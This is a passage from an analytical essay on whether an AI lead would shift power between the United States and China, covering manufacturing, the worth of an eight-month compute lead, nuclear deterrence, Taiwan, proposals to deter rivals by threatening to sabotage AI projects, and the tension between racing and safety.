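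AI is most likely to produce economic gains in manufacturing, which makes up about a quarter of China's economy and a tenth of America's. China produces more than a quarter of the world's manufactured goods. A model that inspects welds or predicts when a motor will fail can be small enough to run on chips that the United States doesn't restrict. According to the International Federation of Robotics, Chinese factories installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than the rest of the world combined, while American factories installed 34,000. These factories can also supply data for training the next robots.

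Humanoid robots are a less certain advantage for China. Chinese companies made most of the roughly 13,000 shipped worldwide in 2025, according to the research firm Omdia, but many went to laboratories, showrooms and entertainers. China can clearly build the bodies cheaply, but teaching the robots to do useful work may take a lot of computing power, and American developers have more of it.

China also generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, so it can more easily run inefficient chips. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that Huawei's largest server system used 2.3 times as much power as Nvidia's for the same amount of computation. Needing that much extra power would be a serious problem for an American company waiting years for a grid connection, but for a Chinese company it mostly means higher electricity costs.

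Raising factory output with AI would not necessarily make China richer. Its factory prices fell in 2023, 2024 and 2025, partly because industries such as solar panels and electric cars could make more than they could sell at a profit. AI that raises production may push prices down again. Spare capacity is more useful to an armed force, which may need ships and drones faster than commercial buyers would order them. Chinese yards built more than half of the world's merchant tonnage in 2024, and American yards built about 0.1 per cent. At those levels, AI that raised Chinese yards' output by 5 per cent would add far more tonnage than AI that doubled American yards' output.

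## When a lead in AI shifts the balance of power

More ships, better hacking tools and a larger economy give a state power over a rival only if they change what the rival is willing to do. For AI to have that effect, the leading state must use it to threaten or protect something the rival cares about, such as territory, cities or the survival of its government. It must do so before the rival copies the capability or finds a counter, and the rival must be unable to respond with an equally serious threat. Scholars disagree about how quickly a state could do this and which states are best placed to do it.

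### Three accounts of technology and power

*Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, describes the extreme case, in which one AI project gains a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough for it to dominate the world. Bostrom argues that whether this happens depends on how long the step from human-level to far superhuman AI takes, compared with the gap between the leading project and the next one. Competing projects are usually a few months to a few years apart. If the step takes weeks, the leader finishes before anyone else begins. If it takes ten years, several projects will be partway through at once, and probably none will be far enough ahead to dominate.

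In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei proposed a foreign policy based on a milder version of this idea. A coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, expand its AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use AI to gain military superiority and share the benefits with countries that supported it, until even its opponents were better off giving up the contest. Feith also expects computing power to be the decisive factor in the contest with China, ahead of talent, capital, energy and data.

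Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks the country that makes a breakthrough often isn't the one that gains most from it. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that technologies with very wide uses shift power when one country spreads them through its whole economy faster than its rivals. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States pulled ahead by getting machine tools into every kind of factory. Spreading a technology this widely takes decades and many ordinary engineers. Electric motors supplied only about 5 per cent of the power in American factories in 1899, 17 years after Thomas Edison opened his New York power station, and took another 20 years to supply more than half.

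If Ding is right, a lead of a few months hardly matters. He has argued that China is worse at spreading new technology than at inventing it, although its robot-filled factories may be an exception. AI could also spread faster than electricity did, because AI can do some of the engineering work needed to install it.

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, argued that a major innovation favours the armed forces that can afford it and reorganise around it. Britain completed the first aircraft carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, but the Japanese and American navies later made far better use of carriers. The more reorganisation a technology requires, the fewer rivals can copy it and the longer the advantage lasts. Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, takes a similar view of AI. He compared an armed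 force that can't absorb the technology to a guest at a feast with his jaw wired shut (reported in Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, *AI and International Security*, OpenAI, 2026).

Both the PLA and the American armed forces would have trouble reorganising. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026), a report for the research institute RAND, recommends using AI for "mass, deception, mission command, and cyber resilience". Mission command means telling junior officers what to achieve and letting them decide how. The PLA's leaders may find this hard because they distrust their own officers. American forces are more used to delegating, but they have relied on small numbers of very expensive weapons.

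ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won* describes the report's case for mass, in which 950 simple drones beat a smaller number of better ones. The case rests on a model from the First World War, which usually defines a force's strength as the quality of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units. A force of 475 drones would therefore need drones four times as effective to match a force of 950. The model overstates the larger force's advantage because it assumes that every drone can reach every other. Still, if the model is roughly right, cheap AI on small chips could help the country with more factories, regardless of which country leads in data-centre computing power.

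| Account | Who gains | Time needed | What chip controls could achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-improving AI (Bostrom, Amodei) | The first to automate AI research | Weeks to a few years | A great deal, if they hold at the right moment |
| Wide economic use (Ding) | The country that uses AI most broadly | Decades | Little, unless chips stay scarce for ordinary users |
| Military reorganisation (Horowitz) | Forces that change how they fight | Years to decades | A modest delay |

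### What an eight-month lead is worth

American government testers put the best Chinese model about eight months behind the American frontier. Suppose the follower stays exactly that far behind, reaching each level of effective compute eight months after the leader. The leader's advantage at any moment is then whatever it has gained in the last eight months. If effective compute grows g-fold a year:

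advantage = g^(8/12)

With slow progress, say a doubling every year, the advantage is 1.6 times. With steady tenfold growth each year, it is 4.6 times. In the accelerating case, growth starts at tenfold a year, but the exponent doubles every eight months, so the yearly rate rises to a hundredfold and then ten-thousandfold.

| Progress | Advantage after 8 months | After 16 months | After two years |
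|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1.6 times | 1.6 times | 1.6 times |
| Steady | 4.6 times | 4.6 times | 4.6 times |
| Accelerating | 9 times | 84 times | 7,000 times |

On Amodei's invented scale, the leader solves 4 percentage points more coding tasks than the follower in the slow case and 13 points more in the steady case. In the accelerating case, the gap is 77 points after two years, although the follower is still only eight months behind.

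If AI progresses slowly, the leader can sell slightly better products and find some software flaws first. A rival can make up much of the difference by running its own model for longer.

If AI progresses steadily, the leading country gains a real advantage in hacking, but much less in the rest of warfare. If both armies need two years to adopt a new planning system, the leader has it in service eight months earlier. To benefit from those eight months, its government would have to know it was ahead, start a crisis or a war, and get what it wanted before the other side's system was in service.

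A lead in AI could matter much more if AI speeds up research. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes research on detecting submarines ten times as fast. The following decade would then bring a century of progress at the normal rate, and it would end before the last of America's planned Columbia-class submarines had gone on its first deployment. At that speed, an eight-month lead would be worth almost seven years of ordinary research, about as much as one Pentagon official thought the Soviet Union had gained from the Toshiba machines. Those machines did not overturn the naval balance.

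Developing a military system also takes more than research. Suppose a network for tracking submarines would normally take ten years, four for design and six for building, launching and testing. If AI makes the design work ten times as fast, the network still takes 6.4 years. A rival that starts eight months later and can build just as quickly finishes eight months later. Even a huge lead in effective compute therefore gives a state little new power unless the state can act through software alone or build much faster than its rival.

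### Nuclear weapons as a limit on coercion

To dominate China, the United States would have to overcome its nuclear weapons. A state has a secure second strike if enough of its weapons would survive any attack to inflict terrible damage in return. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, thinks AI is unlikely to take that away. His essay appears in a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that matches people at most kinds of intellectual work.)

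Fearon compares a contest between major powers without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can usually win. Nuclear weapons turn it into an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more may win even if it is much weaker. North Korea has a tiny economy and less than half of South Korea's population, but nobody can safely invade it.

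Even a four-year monopoly on nuclear weapons, which everyone had seen work, gave the United States only limited control. Between 1945 and 1949, the Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin. The United States had few bombs at the time, and its leaders did not think the public would tolerate using them in a surprise attack.

In a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discussed how AI might remove a rival's second strike, its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. An attacker could find and destroy all of the rival's nuclear weapons, block the orders to fire them, or shoot down the missiles that survived.

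Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly have to listen for submarines, and modern ones are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with each other. AI could help to find them by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites that look for wakes. But the attacker would need a vast number of sensors, some of them in waters the other side controls, and the defender could play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers to mislead the sensors. Missing even one submarine would be disastrous for the attacker, because it can carry as many as 200 warheads.

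China and Russia keep some missiles on large trucks that move between hiding places. AI is well suited to searching satellite images for the trucks, and could greatly shrink the area an attacker has to bomb. But the countermeasures are cheap and don't require good AI. The defender can hang netting over roads, build decoys, drive at night or, in a war, shoot at the satellites.

A missile defence system has less than 30 minutes to track perhaps hundreds of objects moving at 20 times the speed of sound and tell the warheads from the decoys. An American system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's could cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years, according to a figure Winter-Levy cites. Even if a country's missile defences were perfect, an enemy could still deliver bombs by underwater drone or smuggle them in.

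Hacking is the most likely way for AI to damage nuclear command systems, and the hardest for outsiders to assess. The American command system has more than 150 parts, some states have bunkers 700 metres underground, and British submarines carry sealed orders for use if their government is destroyed, so an attacker could disrupt communications for a while and still face retaliation.

The attacker has to succeed almost everywhere at once. If it must destroy n launchers and submarines, and has an independent chance p of destroying each, then:

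chance of destroying all of them = p^n

An attacker with a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 targets has a 0.6 per cent chance of destroying them all. That rises to 37 per cent if the chance for each target is 99 per cent, and to 90 per cent if it is 99.9 per cent. These figures assume that failures are independent, which they wouldn't be in a real attack. One good decoy might fool every sensor, or one breakthrough might expose every launcher. The attacker couldn't find out in advance which would happen, because nobody can rehearse a surprise attack on another country's whole arsenal.

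Some American strategists would accept a strike that left China with some nuclear weapons. Their approach, damage limitation, treats losing two cities as very different from losing 20. If AI made such a strike more effective, American threats might become more believable. But China has roughly 600 warheads, so a strike that destroyed 90 per cent of them would leave about 60. A president seems unlikely to accept that risk for anything short of national survival.

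### The argument that AI could make a disarming strike affordable

Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that the cost of missile defense, more than physics, has protected nuclear arsenals. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender runs out of money first. That would reverse if AI did most of the engineering and cut the interceptor's cost to $100,000.

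Pimpale thinks AI could cut the cost of military hardware to about a tenth by the mid-2030s. The country leading in AI could then afford radar satellites that detect submarines' wakes, laser satellites that can search up to 200 metres below the sea's surface, underwater drones that follow what the satellites find, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. With more accurate missiles and smaller warheads, a first strike might kill tens of thousands of people rather than millions, which could weaken the moral taboo against it.

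The cost estimate looks optimistic on Pimpale's own evidence. At two American rocket companies, production accounts for 31 to 51 per cent of spending, and research and administration for the rest. If AI made research and administration free, total costs would fall by a factor of only two or three. A tenfold reduction would also require production costs to fall by a factor of three to five, but Pimpale's forecast doesn't rely on better robots. The interceptor example requires a hundredfold reduction. Some parts could still become much cheaper. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 and may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of components.

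The leader would also have to build all this in view of its rivals, who would have years to add missiles or hide more of them. Winter-Levy thinks the danger depends on whether AI progress turns into a military advantage faster than other states can adapt. He worries more about better software for analysing intelligence than about satellites, because rivals might not notice the software. China would see no sign of an American program that found launchers in images the United States already collects. Similarly, at times between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy was better at tracking Soviet submarines than most people realised, though never good enough for a disarming strike.

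If AI progress continues at a steady pace, an eight-month lead is very unlikely to let the United States disarm China. That conclusion would be much less certain if progress accelerated as in the example above, but a president who tried it would still risk losing many cities by relying on a system that had never faced a real test.

A smaller improvement could still do harm by frightening the other side. Government Executive (2018) reported a RAND finding that AI could undermine a state's "sense of security" even if it improved missile tracking only modestly. A nervous government might build more warheads, let junior officers fire them or prepare to launch on the first warning. Those measures would protect its ability to retaliate but also make an accidental war more likely.

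### Taiwan

A smaller military lead matters most where both sides care a great deal about the outcome but neither wants to risk nuclear war. Taiwan is the obvious case. The Special Competitive Studies Project's *Offset X Evolved* (2025) opens with an imagined war there in 2027. Fearon thinks better AI targeting could help China knock out American bases and ships in the first days of a war. But he expects AI to favour defenders overall, because attackers have to cross open ground or water, where sensors can find them. If he is right, AI could make Taiwan harder to invade even if China's AI is as good as America's.

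Taiwan's factories also make most of the world's advanced chips, including Nvidia's. Before the controls, a war that wrecked those factories would have cut off the chip supply of both Chinese and American AI companies. Chinese companies now get far fewer of these chips, so such a war would hurt them less, while the United States would lose more than before.

If Taiwan's factories stopped, a year of Huawei's output at the 2026 rate would cut the American advantage in computing power from eightfold to about fivefold. With the factories running, Nvidia adds far more computing power each year than Huawei does, mostly for the United States and its partners.

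The export controls give China only a weak reason to start a war over Taiwan. China still buys huge numbers of ordinary chips from the island, and a blockade or invasion would put most of its foreign trade at risk. If Beijing captured the chip factories, it could not keep them running without foreign machines, parts and engineers. Its claim to Taiwan is decades older than the AI industry. The controls have probably removed one modest restraint on Beijing without giving it a strong new motive.

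The motive could grow if Chinese leaders thought they were running out of time. Karl Mueller of RAND, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, cites Japan in 1941 as a country that went into a disastrous war out of strategic desperation. The United States had cut off oil exports to Japan that summer, and the Japanese navy's reserves would have lasted perhaps two years. A shortage of AI chips does not create such a deadline, since China can keep using the chips it has and make more. But a government that believed Bostrom's account, and thought an American company was months away from self-improving AI, might think it faced one.

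### Sabotage as a deterrent

A government in that position could attack the AI project itself. Mueller lists possible targets, including data centres, chip factories, power supplies and researchers, and methods ranging from hacking and bribery to assassination and missiles. He also points out that China might not want to stop American progress. It could let the Americans reach AGI first, then steal or copy the results and try to make better use of them. A country that is copying a model has good reason not to destroy it, and the evidence on distillation fits that strategy well.

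In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed using the threat of sabotage to keep the peace. They argue that a state that builds superintelligence, or AI far better than people at nearly everything, might dominate its rivals or lose control of the system. Its rivals can't accept either outcome, and they can act because AI projects are easy to sabotage. They could first covertly spoil a training run, then hack a data centre's power or cooling, and finally bomb it. In their view, if both sides know this, neither will dare to make an open bid for dominance.

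Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. To keep it stable, they want governments to make clear how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see enough of what goes on inside the data centres.

That last condition is the hardest to meet. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* explains that nuclear deterrence works through retaliation after an attack, while MAIM requires a state to act before its rival finishes. The state therefore has to know how far the rival has got. Satellite images of Huawei's Horinger campus gave outside analysts only a rough idea of how many chips it held, and images of cooling units don't show what kind of model the chips are training. A spy agency would know more, but it could easily miss an algorithmic improvement that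 exists only in a few researchers' files.

In *Refining MAIM*, MIRI, a research institute that considers superintelligence extremely dangerous, accepts the basic picture of the rivalry. But it objects that nobody has said clearly which step would trigger sabotage, and it doubts that governments would carry out their threats. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, adds that the victim might not know who had attacked it. A sabotaged training run can also look the same as one that failed on its own.

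Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND called the threats of sabotage proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* "unilateral and coercive". The paper's defenders have a better answer to this charge of aggression. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* argues that a bid for total dominance is itself coercive, so threatening to sabotage it is a form of self-defence, and that norms will change as governments come to understand the stakes. This may be right, but it doesn't help a government tell whether its rival is making such a bid.

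Deterrence also conflicts with good security. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) supports some use of deterrence but warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile attack would be left. American companies are under pressure to protect their models from Chinese spies, and stronger protection would leave only more violent ways of stopping their projects.

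Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) relies on the threat of sabotage to restrain a rival's AI project. Chip controls can achieve some of the same aims with much less danger, because they slow the project openly and without breaking into anything. But China has no comparable way to slow American AI except by withholding rare earths, and a state that can't respond in kind may be more tempted by sabotage.

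### Time for safety or a faster race

Many people who worry about losing control of AI support export controls because a country with a comfortable lead has time to be careful. Amodei argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that denying chips to autocracies would give democracies a buffer of time to build powerful AI more carefully. If the two sides were level, any pause would give China the lead.

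The arithmetic supports this up to a point. With steady tenfold growth a year, a leader that is eight months ahead can stop for four months to test its models and still have 2.2 times the follower's effective compute. A second pause of that length would use up the rest of its lead. The leader also can't be sure how much time it has, because the American and British tests gave different lags. If it relied on the longer estimate and paused for six months, it could lose its lead.

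A bigger problem is that the lead over China belongs to several competing American companies. If Anthropic paused for four months, OpenAI or Google would probably overtake it long before a Chinese company did. Export controls can create time for safety work, but Washington would need domestic rules or an agreement among the companies to make sure they used the time that way.

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security, and that the consequences will get worse as models improve. A RAND study describes the wider race as a possible prisoner's dilemma. Each country might be better off if both slowed down, but each fears that slowing down alone would give the other a decisive lead. *Against racing to AGI* argues for cooperation and some deterrence instead.

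This fear depends on what governments believe they would gain by winning. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, blame an all-out race on the expectation that the first country to reach AGI will enjoy an overwhelming and lasting advantage. US officials' talk of the largest possible lead can strengthen that expectation in Beijing, and the chip controls back that talk with action. It is less clear that the controls have made the race much faster, since American companies were already racing one another and Beijing had been pursuing self-sufficiency in chips for years before 2022.

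Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, thinks the most dangerous period is the one before AGI arrives, when governments can only guess at each other's progress, and that a faster and more open race would shorten it. The race could plausibly speed up, but Anthropic's cuts to METR's report suggest that it is unlikely to become more open.

A lead could also help bring about an agreement with China, if Beijing concluded that it couldn't win and Washington offered to relax the controls in return for limits on dangerous AI. But Pimpale points out that a country well ahead has little reason to accept limits that mainly help the other side, and that past arms-control treaties worked when they burdened both sides about equally. In 1946 the United States, still the only nuclear power, proposed international control of atomic energy, and the Soviet Union refused. The two countries signed their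 first treaty limiting strategic weapons in 1972, after the Soviets had roughly caught up. But Fearon thinks both governments share an interest in keeping AI from helping terrorists make biological weapons, and they could pursue that whoever is ahead.

Inspectors enforcing any agreement to limit the training of large models would need to know where the chips are, and few outsiders know where the smuggled chips went. Export controls concentrate most of the world's AI computing power in countries where inspectors could find it, but they also give Chinese buyers a reason to hide theirs.

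Some RAND researchers would put less weight on who is ahead. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI industry harder to cripple and to prepare defences against new AI-enabled weapons, without trying either to win the race or to slow it. Another RAND paper, from July 2026, argues that a country that isn't first to develop advanced AI could still pull ahead if it copes better with the accidents and disruption that follow.
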